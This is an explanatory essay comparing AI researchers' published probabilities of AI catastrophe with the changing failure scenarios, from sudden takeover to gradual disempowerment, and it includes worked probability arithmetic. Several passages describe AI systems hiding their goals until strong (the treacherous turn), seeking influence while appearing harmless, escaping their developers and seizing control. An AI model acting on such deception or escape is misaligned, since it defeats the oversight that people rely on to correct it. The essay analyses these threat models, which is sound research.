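# Whether AI researchers' stated odds of catastrophe moved when their failure scenarios changed

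## What the stated probabilities mean and how the failure scenarios changed

Many people who work on artificial intelligence have publicly estimated the probability that it will lead to a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. People informally call this number p(doom). The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used the term first, in a 2009 comment on the discussion site LessWrong. It became widely known in 2023, after the release of the language model GPT-4, when Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other prominent computer scientists began to warn about the risks of AI. Meanwhile, the usual account of how a catastrophe would happen was changing. In the best-known account from 2014, one AI system quickly becomes more capable than everything else and seizes control. By 2025, many researchers were describing a slower process in which people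 hand over work and decisions to AI systems until they can no longer control their own societies.

Suppose a researcher said in 2015 that the chance of catastrophe was about one in three, and had a sudden takeover in mind. Ten years later the researcher thinks a sudden takeover is unlikely and expects a gradual loss of control, but still says one in three. How much to trust that number depends on why it stayed the same. Catastrophe may be possible in many ways, so that ruling one out leaves the others. The researcher may have held the conclusion first and found new reasons for it when the old ones weakened. Or the number may always have been too rough to reflect a change. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo raised the second possibility, motivated reasoning, in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* in January 2019. He also argued that people who feared nuclear weapons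 in the 1930s could have had several unrelated reasons and still have been right.

### What p(doom) refers to

Extinction is the narrowest of the events that these probabilities refer to. An AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over the future against human wishes, need not kill anyone. The widest term in common use is existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Toby Ord defined to include extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Since extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, nobody can consistently give existential catastrophe a lower probability than extinction. Someone can consistently give takeover a lower probability than extinction, because people could die out from a weapon designed using AI, with no AI system ever in charge.

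A person's stated probability can more than double depending on which event it refers to. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the probability that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, but the probability of an AI takeover at about 20%.

Some estimates also cover a fixed period. In 2023, the research project AI Impacts asked AI researchers about the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within the next 100 years, and the median answer was 5%. Other estimates are conditional. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at several laboratories and for the British government, gave 50% in October 2026 on the assumption that someone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Bengio's 20%, from 2023, factored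 in a 50% chance that AI would reach human level within a decade, so the same beliefs would have produced a higher figure if he had assumed that it would.

A stated probability can also be either the speaker's own judgment or one adjusted for other people's views. In 2024 Hinton put his own impression above 50% and his estimate after allowing for the views of others at 10–20%. Someone who reports the second kind of number may hardly change it when their own reasons change, because it depends heavily on other people's opinions.

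The gradual scenarios make these distinctions matter more. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) separates several moments that forecasters often treat as one, including the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer affect the outcome, the point at which AI systems are visibly in charge, and the point at which everyone is dead. These might fall within weeks of one another in a sudden takeover, but they could be decades apart in a gradual one, and the last might never come. A forecaster could therefore give quite different probabilities for each happening by 2050. Two estimates from the same person are comparable only when the event, the deadline and the conditions match.

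### From one takeover to many small steps

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set the terms of the early debate in *Superintelligence* (2014), which combined three ideas. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not share any human goal. The second is that once machines reach roughly human level, their abilities may grow explosively. The third is that the first system to grow this way could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to overcome all opposition and shape the whole future alone. Ten years later, a retrospective in the magazine Quillette (2024) presented the argument as a chain of steps that ends with doom as the very likely default.

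In this scenario, people might have no warning, because a system with unwanted goals has a reason to hide them while it is still weak. Its makers could otherwise correct it or switch it off. It would cooperate until it was too strong for anyone to resist, and then stop cooperating. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. Good behavior during testing would therefore be poor evidence of good behavior later.

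Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, thought things would probably not go wrong this way, and told a two-part story instead. The first part is about measurement. Trial and error works well for goals that give quick, measurable feedback, such as persuading a voter, and badly for goals such as helping that voter work out what to want. Machine learning widens the gap between how well we pursue the two kinds of goal. In the story, police forces reduce complaints and make people feel safer, eventually by hiding information about their failures. Companies raise profits, eventually by manipulating people and capturing their regulators. For a while people fix the measures as problems appear. Later the fixes become too complicated for human reasoning, so people automate those too. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that people have lost control.

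The second part of *What failure looks like* is about systems that seek influence. Training favors systems that perform well, and a system that wants influence would perform well to gain it. Such systems would spend years being useful and looking harmless. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack could set off a cascade of failures when people depend too heavily on automation to recover. The buildup is slow but the end may be abrupt, and Christiano described the first part as going out with a whimper and the second as going out with a bang. He wrote that if AI improves fast enough, his expectations move back towards the picture he was rejecting, with the same problems playing out inside one laboratory instead of across the world. He also warned that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be very unlikely, so a person's favored scenario can account for a small part of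 their total probability of catastrophe.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) dropped more of the original assumptions. Their scenario needs no jump in ability, no deception and no coordinated attempt by AI systems to gain power. They argue that economies and states now serve human interests fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP and payments to labor about 60%. If AI takes over the work, money stops flowing mainly to workers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies' profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Companies that gain from automation use their growing wealth to influence laws and culture in its favor, and firms or countries that hold back lose ground to competitors that don't. Kulveit and colleagues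 hold that aligning individual AI systems is not enough, because all this could happen while each system does exactly what its owner wants.

They describe two end states. In "relative disempowerment", people stay rich, perhaps through welfare payments or owning capital, but have less and less influence over the economy. In "absolute disempowerment", they can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. They consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential, and they think disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction.

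In gradual scenarios, humans lose influence over time, but progress in AI does not have to be slow. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, describes them as a new class of accounts and says they share the assumption that technological progress in AI continues without interruption.

### Which conclusions needed the jump

Tom Adamczewski, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined the change while it was under way. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), he found that three of the conclusions in Bostrom's argument depended on a discontinuity, meaning a sudden jump in the abilities of one system.

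Adamczewski argued that a decisive strategic advantage is hard to explain if many developers improve at a similar pace, because a system that could overpower everyone must be far ahead of other AI systems as well as of people. He thought steady progress also weakened the claim that nobody can solve alignment by trial and error, since developers would have a series of weaker systems to learn from. Some of those systems would presumably try to deceive their makers and get caught, which makes a treacherous turn less likely. Without these arguments, he said, the book doesn't adequately support its conclusion that existential catastrophe is the likely outcome.

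Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace kept the concern with alignment but dropped the discontinuity. They argued that if AI systems become more capable than people, the AI systems' values will end up shaping the future, regardless of how capable the systems are relative to one another. But they seemed undecided on whether this would be an existential catastrophe. Other writers turned to risks that have little to do with alignment, such as misuse, war between great powers, or competition that slowly erodes human values. Adamczewski judged that these risks were rarely existential in scale, and that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than Bostrom's. Anyone who had moved to them from *Superintelligence* and kept a high probability of existential catastrophe therefore had weaker support for it, at least in 2019. Adamczewski's judgment is now out of date in one respect, because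 six years later Kulveit and colleagues wrote at length and claimed outright that the outcome would be an existential catastrophe.

Trial and error helps only if people act on early warnings. A misaligned system may be useful enough that its owners keep running it, and a series of accidents could lead to years of political dispute, with bans in some countries and faster development in others. Gradual progress is therefore still dangerous, though safer than a sudden jump, and reasonable people can differ widely on how much safer.

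Researchers can also stop assuming a sudden jump in AI abilities and still expect fast progress. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expected AI to start improving itself in a rapid loop within two to ten years, yet wrote that its model contained no discontinuities. Its curves are continuous but very steep, and the group compared them to the face of Mount Everest. For Adamczewski's purposes, a steep enough curve may be much the same as a jump. If abilities double every few weeks, there is little time for trial and error, and a two-month lead over a rival is large.

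The move towards gradual scenarios was never universal, and some of it has recently reversed. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within a year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*) estimated that actual progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By November the group had changed its mind about the pace. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*) estimated that AI was already making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They all now expected AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

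Christiano, who wrote the best-known gradual story, has moved in the same direction. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that he saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarizes the danger Christiano described as a swarm of AI agents that gains control of the company that built it, copies itself across the internet and overthrows the government. That is much closer to the failure scenarios of 2014 than to those of 2019. Others disagree about the odds of rapid progress. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave more than 50% to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and the researcher Ege Erdil gave about 20%.

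### How the total depends on the scenarios

The arithmetic that connects a scenario to a stated probability is short. Let D stand for catastrophe, under one fixed meaning. Let F be a fast takeoff, in which AI passes from roughly human level to far beyond it so quickly that there is little time to react, and let G be a gradual takeoff. Assume for now that someone does build powerful AI, so that exactly one of F and G happens. Write P(D|F) for the probability of catastrophe given a fast takeoff, and P(D|G) for the same given a gradual one. Then

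P(D) = P(D|F)P(F) + P(D|G)P(G)

This identity holds for anyone whose probabilities are consistent. For example, a person might give catastrophe a 50% chance after a fast takeoff and a 10% chance after a gradual one, and at first think a fast takeoff is 60% likely. Their total probability of catastrophe is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 34%. If they later come to think a fast takeoff is only 20% likely and change nothing else, the total falls to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 18%.

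Because P(G) is just 1 − P(F), the size of the move follows directly:

change in P(D) = [P(D|F) − P(D|G)] × change in P(F)

as long as the two conditional probabilities stay where they are. In the example the gap between them is 40 percentage points and P(F) falls by 0.4, which gives the fall of 16 points. The product is close to zero only if P(F) barely moved or if the two conditional probabilities are close together. Anyone whose P(F) did fall a long way, and whose total stayed put, must either see nearly the same danger in both kinds of takeoff or have changed something else at the same time.

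| Estimate | P(F) | Catastrophe if fast | Catastrophe if gradual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 50% | 10% | 34% |
| Only P(F) falls | 20% | 50% | 10% | 18% |
| P(F) falls and the gradual case looks worse | 20% | 50% | 30% | 34% |
| Similar danger either way, before | 60% | 50% | 45% | 48% |
| Similar danger either way, after | 20% | 50% | 45% | 46% |

The third row shows what an unchanged total requires in this example. The person must come to think a gradual takeoff is three times as dangerous as before, with a 30% chance of catastrophe instead of 10%. More pessimism about fast takeoffs alone would not be enough, since even if catastrophe were certain after a fast takeoff, the total would return only to 28%. A claim that the total is unchanged is therefore fairly easy to question by asking what the person learned over that period about the dangers of gradual progress.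 Having read *Gradual Disempowerment* and found it convincing would be a relevant answer.

Someone who changes their favored scenario is also claiming more than someone who only lowers P(F). In the example, after P(F) falls to 20%, the fast route still contributes 10 of the 18 points and the gradual route contributes 8. This person thinks a gradual takeoff is far more likely than a fast one, but should still name the fast one as the likelier source of catastrophe. To name the gradual one, they would need a P(D|G) above 12.5%, which would put the total above 20%. So someone who says that catastrophe will probably come gradually reveals something about how dangerous they think gradual progress is, as well as how fast they expect AI to improve. However, the two cases are defined by the speed of takeoff, so Christiano's "bang", a sudden collapse after years of slow change, counts as gradual.

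If the estimate doesn't assume that powerful AI will arrive, changes in its component probabilities have more ways to offset each other. Suppose the estimate has a deadline and the person at first gives an even chance that someone builds powerful AI in time. The 34% then becomes 17%. If P(F) falls as before, the total can still stay at 17% if the chance of powerful AI arriving in time rises to about 94%. A person who became less worried about takeoff speed and more impressed by the pace of progress might therefore report the same figure throughout, sincerely and for good reasons.

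The meaning of D can also change. Suppose that a person's figure referred to extinction in 2015 and now refers to existential catastrophe, which includes extinction as well as futures in which people are alive and rich but have no influence. If the figure is the same, the person's probability of extinction has fallen by the probability they now assign to those added futures, but readers couldn't tell this from the published figure.

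## Which researchers' numbers moved, and whether their scenarios moved too

Shifts of meaning like this one are common in the published estimates. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* lists figures from fifteen people and records what each was estimating. Five of them gave figures in more than one year, but only the philosopher Joe Carlsmith answered the same question both times. AI Impacts calls the list an incomplete early draft and last updated it in December 2023. It gives a 2019 figure as Christiano's latest, although he had published several new ones in April 2023.

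Interviews and forum posts add a few more repeated estimates. The full set includes two clear cases of a number moving while the favored scenario stayed the same. There is no clear case of someone changing their favored scenario while still giving the same number for the same event.

### Christiano, 2019 to 2026

Christiano has the longest series of estimates. In August 2019, a few months after publishing *What failure looks like*, he said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* that failing to align AI made the future about 10% worse on average across all possible outcomes. This is an expected loss, not a probability of catastrophe, since a 10% chance of losing everything and a 20% chance of losing half both come to 10%. His figure also covered only one kind of failure, in which people try to build an AI that does what they want and end up with one that isn't even trying to. He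 called the 10% made up, and said it would be higher if AI came soon.

He thought the figure was lower than most alignment researchers would give, because he saw several "saving throws", a role-playing game term for a last chance to escape harm. There might be no serious problem, though he put the odds that there was one at about two to one. If there was, people might cope with it as it came up, solve it on paper in advance, or see the danger and decline to build the AI. Even an unaligned AI might not be that bad. He granted that these chances are correlated, because a society that can't solve the technical problem is also more likely to fail at coordinating. He said it would change his mind to see an AI behave well only so that it could betray people later, despite modest efforts to prevent this.

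In December 2021 Christiano gave the podcast host Daniel Filan a similar figure, a future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. If people failed at alignment completely, he said, the loss would be close to 100%. By default, he expected the world to "gradually drift off the rails". He compared humanity to a very rich person who gives subordinates instructions, sees nothing happen, and can't work out whom to hold accountable. He expected this partly because he doubted people would push back very hard. If they did, violent conflict could follow, and they would probably lose because AI systems would be running most of the militaries that mattered.

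This scenario was gradual only by the field's standards. Christiano expected one to five years between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labor obsolete. He guessed that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the sudden-takeover view, would say there was a good chance it would take only a month.

Christiano's April 2023 figures, which the previous section rounded, look much higher. He gave 46% for an irreversibly messed-up future and 22% for an AI takeover. The 22% consisted of 15% for takeover by systems that people build and 7% for takeover by smarter systems that those systems would build. He also gave 20% for most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI, including 11 percentage points for deaths caused by takeover.

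Most of the rise in Christiano's figures over four years, from 10% to 10–20% and then 46%, comes from a change of question. About 24 of the 46 points are for disasters without a takeover, which he had explicitly left out in 2019. The other 22 points, for a takeover, are closer to what he was estimating before. A 22% chance of takeover corresponds to an expected loss of 10–20% if a takeover would destroy between 45% and 91% of the future's value. In 2021 he put the damage from complete failure near the top of that range, so his estimate had probably risen a little. He is a useful comparison case because his published figures more than quadrupled while his scenario stayed gradual and his opinion changed only a little.

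By November 2026 the scenario had changed as well. Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself, told Patel that the risk of AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and would be significantly higher if developers didn't slow down to take precautions. A week earlier he had opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying that there was a high risk of takeover within three years. According to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*, Christiano defined takeover as AI systems being in control and anyone who wanted to stop them being as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he put the three-year chance at close to one half if AI companies fail to take proactive steps.

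He attributed the change to the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month, and to a finding about Anthropic by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). His main short-term worry was that AI is taking over more of the work of developing AI, which could speed up progress further.

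Some of his reasons for hope from 2019 had also weakened. He had hoped people would decline to build dangerous AI, but he now thought slowing down would put companies at a disadvantage, because their security is so poor that a rival could steal the models or the methods and carry on. In 2019 he gave at least a one-in-three chance of solving the safety problem on paper in advance. In 2026, according to Patel, he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

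Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover without precautions at about 50% in both 2023 and 2026, but his beliefs changed a great deal between the two estimates, and the match is close to a coincidence. In 2023 he estimated a 50% chance that AI systems built by people would take over if nobody made any effort to avoid it, and 15% given realistic efforts. The 2026 estimate assumed that companies don't take precautions, which is a milder condition than nobody making any effort at all. More importantly, the 2023 figure assumed that powerful AI had already arrived, whenever that might be, while the 2026 figure covers only three years. If he still thought that powerful AI without precautions was 50% likely to take over, he would have to be almost certain that it will arrive by 2029. In 2021 he had given only a 5–10% chance that AI would take over most human jobs within ten years.

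Christiano's favored scenario changed from a society that loses track of what its machines are doing, in 2021, to a swarm of agents that overthrows a government, in 2026, though one set of beliefs can explain both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, comments that, except for the timing, the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to the one he might have outlined in 2016. *What failure looks like* gives this some support, since it already made an exception for very fast progress. On that reading, Christiano has kept the same view of what happens in a fast takeoff and in a gradual one, and has changed his mind only about which is coming.

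### Carlsmith and Kokotajlo, who answered the same question twice

In 2021 Carlsmith put the probability of existential catastrophe by 2070 from advanced AI that plans and pursues power at about 5%. He got this figure by multiplying the probabilities of six steps. In 2022 he raised it to more than 10% without changing the event, the deadline, or the scenario, in which misaligned systems seek power until they have permanently disempowered humanity.

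In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith described a common way for such estimates to rise. Each time a new model such as GPT-4 appears, people who weren't worried try it and become much more worried. He wrote that this makes sense if they hadn't expected AI to get so much better so soon, but less sense if they could have seen the change coming, because then they should have been more worried already.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, used Carlsmith's breakdown in 2021 and arrived at 77%. That was 72 percentage points higher than Carlsmith's own estimate for the same event that year, while the only clean revision in the AI Impacts list is a rise of at least five points.

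Daniel Kokotajlo is the other person who clearly revised his answer to a single question, but he revised it downward. *AI Futures Project*, an online profile of his organization, recounts that he had been writing detailed forecasts since 2021, when he published *What 2026 Looks Like*. In a 2023 forum discussion he put the probability of doom at 70%, and another participant asked why it had come down from about 85%. He listed what had surprised him. Hinton and Bengio had said publicly that they were worried. The Future of Life Institute had published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and the public and elites had received both the letter and Yudkowsky's podcast interviews better than he expected. The big laboratories, especially OpenAI, kept saying that superintelligence might come soon, that it might kill everyone and that governments should regulate it. Research on alignment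 and on how models work internally had also made some progress.

He then described how this changed which futures seemed likely. He had feared that the big companies would close ranks, insist that AI was safe and dismiss the critics as fanatics, and that the government would believe them until it was too late. That now looked less likely. It looked somewhat more likely that regulation would stop companies from building dangerous AI for years, which would buy time for research. In the bad future he still considered most likely, governments regulate but the rules fail to buy significant time, perhaps because technology companies water them down or because officials fear losing a race with China.

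None of this changed his account of the takeover itself. He wrote that AI abilities were almost exactly on trend for his own scenario, which had a takeover in 2027, and that he had always expected the companies to start racing. In terms of the previous section's formula, his expectations about takeoff had hardly changed, and his probability of catastrophe had fallen because he now expected a better human response.

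Kokotajlo's estimate moved about as much as Carlsmith's when measured in odds. Kokotajlo went from about 5.7 to 1 in favor of doom to about 2.3 to 1, a factor of 2.4. Carlsmith went from 19 to 1 against to at most 9 to 1 against, a factor of at least 2.1. Kokotajlo gave 70% again in a June 2024 interview with the *New York Times*.

Someone else in the same discussion had watched the same events and become more pessimistic. This person agreed that things were going better than their median expectation. But most of their hope had rested on a few especially good futures that they now ruled out, and this outweighed ruling out the worst ones. In one of the good futures, AI progress stalled before reaching human level. In another, humanity handled the danger with unusual competence, with leading laboratories making serious efforts to avoid a race and the public debating detailed proposals for regulation.

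Two people can agree about the news and which futures it rules out, yet move their odds of catastrophe in opposite directions because they had given those futures different probabilities beforehand. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to very bad futures, in which catastrophe is 95% likely, a 30% chance to very good ones, in which it is 10% likely, and a 50% chance to middling ones, in which it is 60% likely. The total is 0.19 + 0.03 + 0.30, or 52%. If the news rules out both the very bad and the very good futures, the total rises to 60%, the figure for the middling ones.

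A third participant put the probability of doom at 20–30%, less than half of Kokotajlo's number. This person thought developers would solve alignment well enough to prevent a takeover by a single system, and saw most of the risk in a gradual scenario involving complex systems of many AIs and an economy that no longer depends on humans. Kokotajlo wrote that anyone below 20% was being very unreasonable.

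### Pairs of numbers that answer different questions

Several other researchers seem to have changed their minds until one reads what they were estimating. AI Impacts gives the following descriptions.

| Person | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Buck Shlegeris | 50% (2020): existential risk from AI | 25% (2023): an AI coup |
| Katja Grace | 7% (2022): AI destroys the world | 19% (2023): a bad future because AI agents with bad goals control cognitive labor |
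| Stuart Armstrong | 33–50% (2014): humanity does not survive, in the context of superintelligence | 5–30% (2020): AI threatens humanity's survival or permanently curtails its potential |
| Rohin Shah | 10% (2019): things go badly without extra work by people focused on the long-term future | 5% (2020): existential risk from AI |

The estimates from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris and from Grace are not good evidence that either changed their mind, because each could have held both of their estimates at once. Shlegeris's later estimate is half his earlier one, but it covers an AI coup, which is only one way for AI to cause an existential catastrophe. Grace's later estimate is nearly three times her earlier one, but it covers a bad future, which could happen without AI destroying the world. She had already dropped the assumption of a sudden jump by 2019, and her 2023 wording, in which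 AI agents come to do most of the world's thinking, doesn't need one either.

Armstrong's figures are the only ones in the list that span the years when the favored scenario was changing. He gave 33–50% in 2014, the year *Superintelligence* came out, and 5–30% in 2020, but he was answering different questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The later question also covers outcomes in which humanity survives but loses its potential, which alone should have raised the number. However, the earlier figure appears to be conditional on someone building superintelligence. If the later one isn't, his doubt about whether that will happen could explain some or all of the fall.

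In 2021 Shah, an alignment researcher, gave a third figure, a 33–70% chance of human extinction if nobody tried to address the problems. This was higher than his 5% from the year before because it assumed a world without any safety work, not because he had changed his mind. Adam Gleave, another alignment researcher, also gave estimates that varied with the amount of safety work. In a single conversation in 2019, he put the chance that AI causes significant harm at 60–70% with no safety efforts, 30–40% with typical efforts and 10–20% with the best possible ones.

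In 2020, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 at 10%. He also gave a 20% chance that humanity would lose its future or control of it, assuming that something more intelligent than people appears this century. The two estimates are consistent if he thought there was an even chance of such an intelligence appearing. AI Impacts lists no later estimate from him.

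Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, may have lowered his estimate slightly. He once divided the century's possible outcomes into thirteen scenarios, and those in which AI causes an existential catastrophe add up to about 25%. AI Impacts gives his more recent figure as 22%, a difference small enough to be noise.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky comes closest to keeping his conclusion after his scenario changed. In the 2000s he wrote mainly about an AI that improves its own design, each improvement making the next one easier, until it is far beyond human ability. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he argued that one such system could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. He was still arguing for sudden progress in September 2021, when he responded live to Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds and told him that its description of the two sides seemed disingenuous. The two men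 published the exchange. In 2022 Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would kill literally everyone at close to 1.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that people don't know how to give an AI the goals they intend, and that a superintelligence with other goals would kill everyone in pursuing them. They think the outcome is much easier to predict than the events leading to it. In the book's example scenario, one AI system hides its aims and escapes from the company that built it. A single system still takes over, but the argument relies less on explosive self-improvement than Yudkowsky's early writing did.

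He is therefore hard to count as someone whose scenario changed but whose number didn't. His emphasis shifted within one family of scenarios, and AI Impacts lists no number from before 2022 to compare with the later ones. Changes are also hard to see in a probability near 1, because even a lot of evidence may barely move it. Going from 99% to 99.9% makes survival ten times less likely, but most people would still call it "close to 1".

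Soares's position changed mostly because the question did. His 77% in 2021 was for catastrophe by 2070, and it allowed for the possibility that nobody would build such systems by then. The book's title is conditional on somebody building them. If he had thought in 2021 that there was an 80% chance of someone building them by 2070, his 77% would already have implied a 96% chance of catastrophe if they did. He did become more pessimistic about the time available. He said in *The Atlantic* in August 2025, in an article reposted as *the ai doomers are getting doomier* (2025), that "We've run out of time" to put adequate safeguards in place.

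### Hinton, Bengio and Amodei

Hinton and Bengio joined the public debate late, so neither has a stated probability from the years when sudden takeover was the usual story. In May 2023 Hinton said at a conference that he had recently changed his views about how well AI systems can reason. Fortune (2023) reported his worry that AI systems would have learned how to manipulate people from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli, and could get people to pull levers for them even if they couldn't do it themselves. His worry followed from a new opinion about what AI can do, not from a move from one account of catastrophe to another.

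His numbers since then have depended heavily on whether he allowed for other people's views. In December 2024 he told the BBC that AI had a 10–20% chance of causing human extinction within thirty years; he had earlier said 10%. His reason, that people have never had to deal with things more intelligent than themselves, is equally compatible with a sudden takeover and a gradual one. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes how he and Christiano both warned at the Toronto lectures in November 2026 that little time was left to solve alignment.

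Bengio told the Associated Press in May 2023 that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton. His 20% estimate from that year factored in when he expected AI to reach human level, so it would have to rise if he came to expect human-level AI sooner and his view of the danger stayed the same. A second estimate from him, with the same components, would be among the most informative.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given odds of catastrophe twice. In October 2023 he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization at 10–25%. In September 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. That was the top of his earlier range, so his estimate may have risen or stayed the same. Both descriptions could include people misusing AI as well as AI taking over, so neither figure is tied to one scenario.

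### Changes in timing without new probabilities of catastrophe

In 2025 and 2026 many of these researchers changed their expectations about when dangerous AI would arrive, first in one direction and then in the other. *MIT Technology Review* reported the first change in December 2025, in a set of interviews with prominent people in AI safety. The journalist spoke to 20 people, including Hinton, Bengio, Kokotajlo and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, to find out whether a bad few months had changed their views. OpenAI's model GPT-5 had disappointed many users that August, investors were talking about an AI bubble, and officials in the Trump administration were saying that events had proved the doomers wrong.

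Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that most of them now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. They still thought that AI as capable as people was possible and extremely dangerous, that the world was far from ready for it, and that governments should regulate it more. Russell said that the case "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought the small delay mattered less than the longer trend. Experts had once expected such AI to take many decades, and now mostly expected it within a few years to 20 years. She said that even 30 years would be reason enough to have many people working on the problem.

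Most people in this group, then, moved their dates later but stayed just as concerned. That is reasonable if their worry has no deadline, but later dates should lower any estimate that does have one. The interviewer didn't ask about the scenarios, so these interviews give little evidence about whether anyone had moved from a sudden takeover to a gradual one.

Kokotajlo's remarks are the easiest to connect with an earlier number. He said that AI policy seemed to be getting worse. In 2023 he had lowered his estimate by 15 points, largely because the political response was better than he expected, so by the same reasoning a worse response should have raised it. Slightly later dates would have lowered it, since in 2023 he had also placed his hopes in buying time. If he was still at 70% at the end of 2025, these two changes may have cancelled out.

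The dates soon moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The much larger move, to 2027, came in November, mainly because of METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. The estimate surprised Lifland and colleagues because, less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a speedup that large by November a probability below 4%.

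Lifland and colleagues open the post with a summary of what they changed, which covers only dates and rates of progress and gives no old or new probability of catastrophe. They do write that companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace their researchers, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave everyone in an extremely bad position. Someone who believes this and now expects at least a year less to prepare would normally become more pessimistic, unless they already expected the companies to be unprepared whenever such an AI arrived.

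Earlier figures from two of the authors could serve as a baseline. Eli Lifland gave 35% in 2022 for a misaligned takeover this century, and Kokotajlo gave 70% in 2023 and 2024. At the end of November 2026, Kokotajlo told Patel that he expected superintelligence in 2027. If he and Lifland answered their old questions again, their answers would show how many percentage points a large, well-documented surprise about speed had moved their estimates.

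### Sorting the cases

Showing that a researcher changed scenarios but kept the same number requires two estimates by that person of the same event, with the same deadline and conditions, and evidence that their favored scenario changed in between. No such evidence exists for any of the people covered here. Yudkowsky's early scenario has no number attached to it, and Christiano's two figures of about 50% have different deadlines. The suspicion that researchers swap scenarios and keep the same number therefore has very little direct support among named individuals, but it may still be true of people who never published their estimates, or of the field as a whole, as new people with new scenarios replace those who left.

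The table sorts the cases by what each person published. Ord, Bengio, Soares, Lifland, Wildeford, Armstrong and Shah are missing because none of them has two comparable numbers with a known scenario for each.

| Favored scenario | Stated probability | Who | How good the comparison is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | Christiano, 2023 to 2026 | Weak: the later figures have deadlines of one and three years |
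| Changed | Unchanged | Nobody clearly; Yudkowsky and Christiano's two figures of about 50% come closest | Yudkowsky has no early number; Christiano's deadlines differ |
| No known change | Changed | Carlsmith, 2021 to 2022 | Good: same event and deadline |
| No known change | Changed | Kokotajlo, 2023 | Good: same term, and he gave his reasons |
| No known change | Changed | Hinton, up to December 2024 | Fair: a small rise, from 10% to 10–20% |
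| No known change | Changed | Christiano, 2019 to 2023; Grace; Shlegeris | Poor: mostly or entirely a change of question |
| No known change | Unchanged | Kokotajlo, 2023 to 2024 | Fair: 70% both times, a year apart |
| No known change | Unchanged | Amodei, 2023 to 2025 | Weak: 25% is within his earlier range, and the wording is loose |

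## The view that a stable number reflects many routes to the same outcome

A researcher who stops believing in a sudden takeover but keeps the same odds of catastrophe can say that the takeover was only part of the case for risk. On this view, the case is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several failures would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Rejecting one scenario removes only part of the total estimate.

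Kaj Sotala made this argument before the gradual scenarios became popular. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), he observed that most discussion followed a single story, in which a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. He thought this could happen but warned against focusing too much on any one scenario. The full chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, varies how large an advantage the AI gains, when it turns against people, how it becomes capable and autonomous, and how many AIs there are, and covers dangerous abilities that could appear well before superintelligence.

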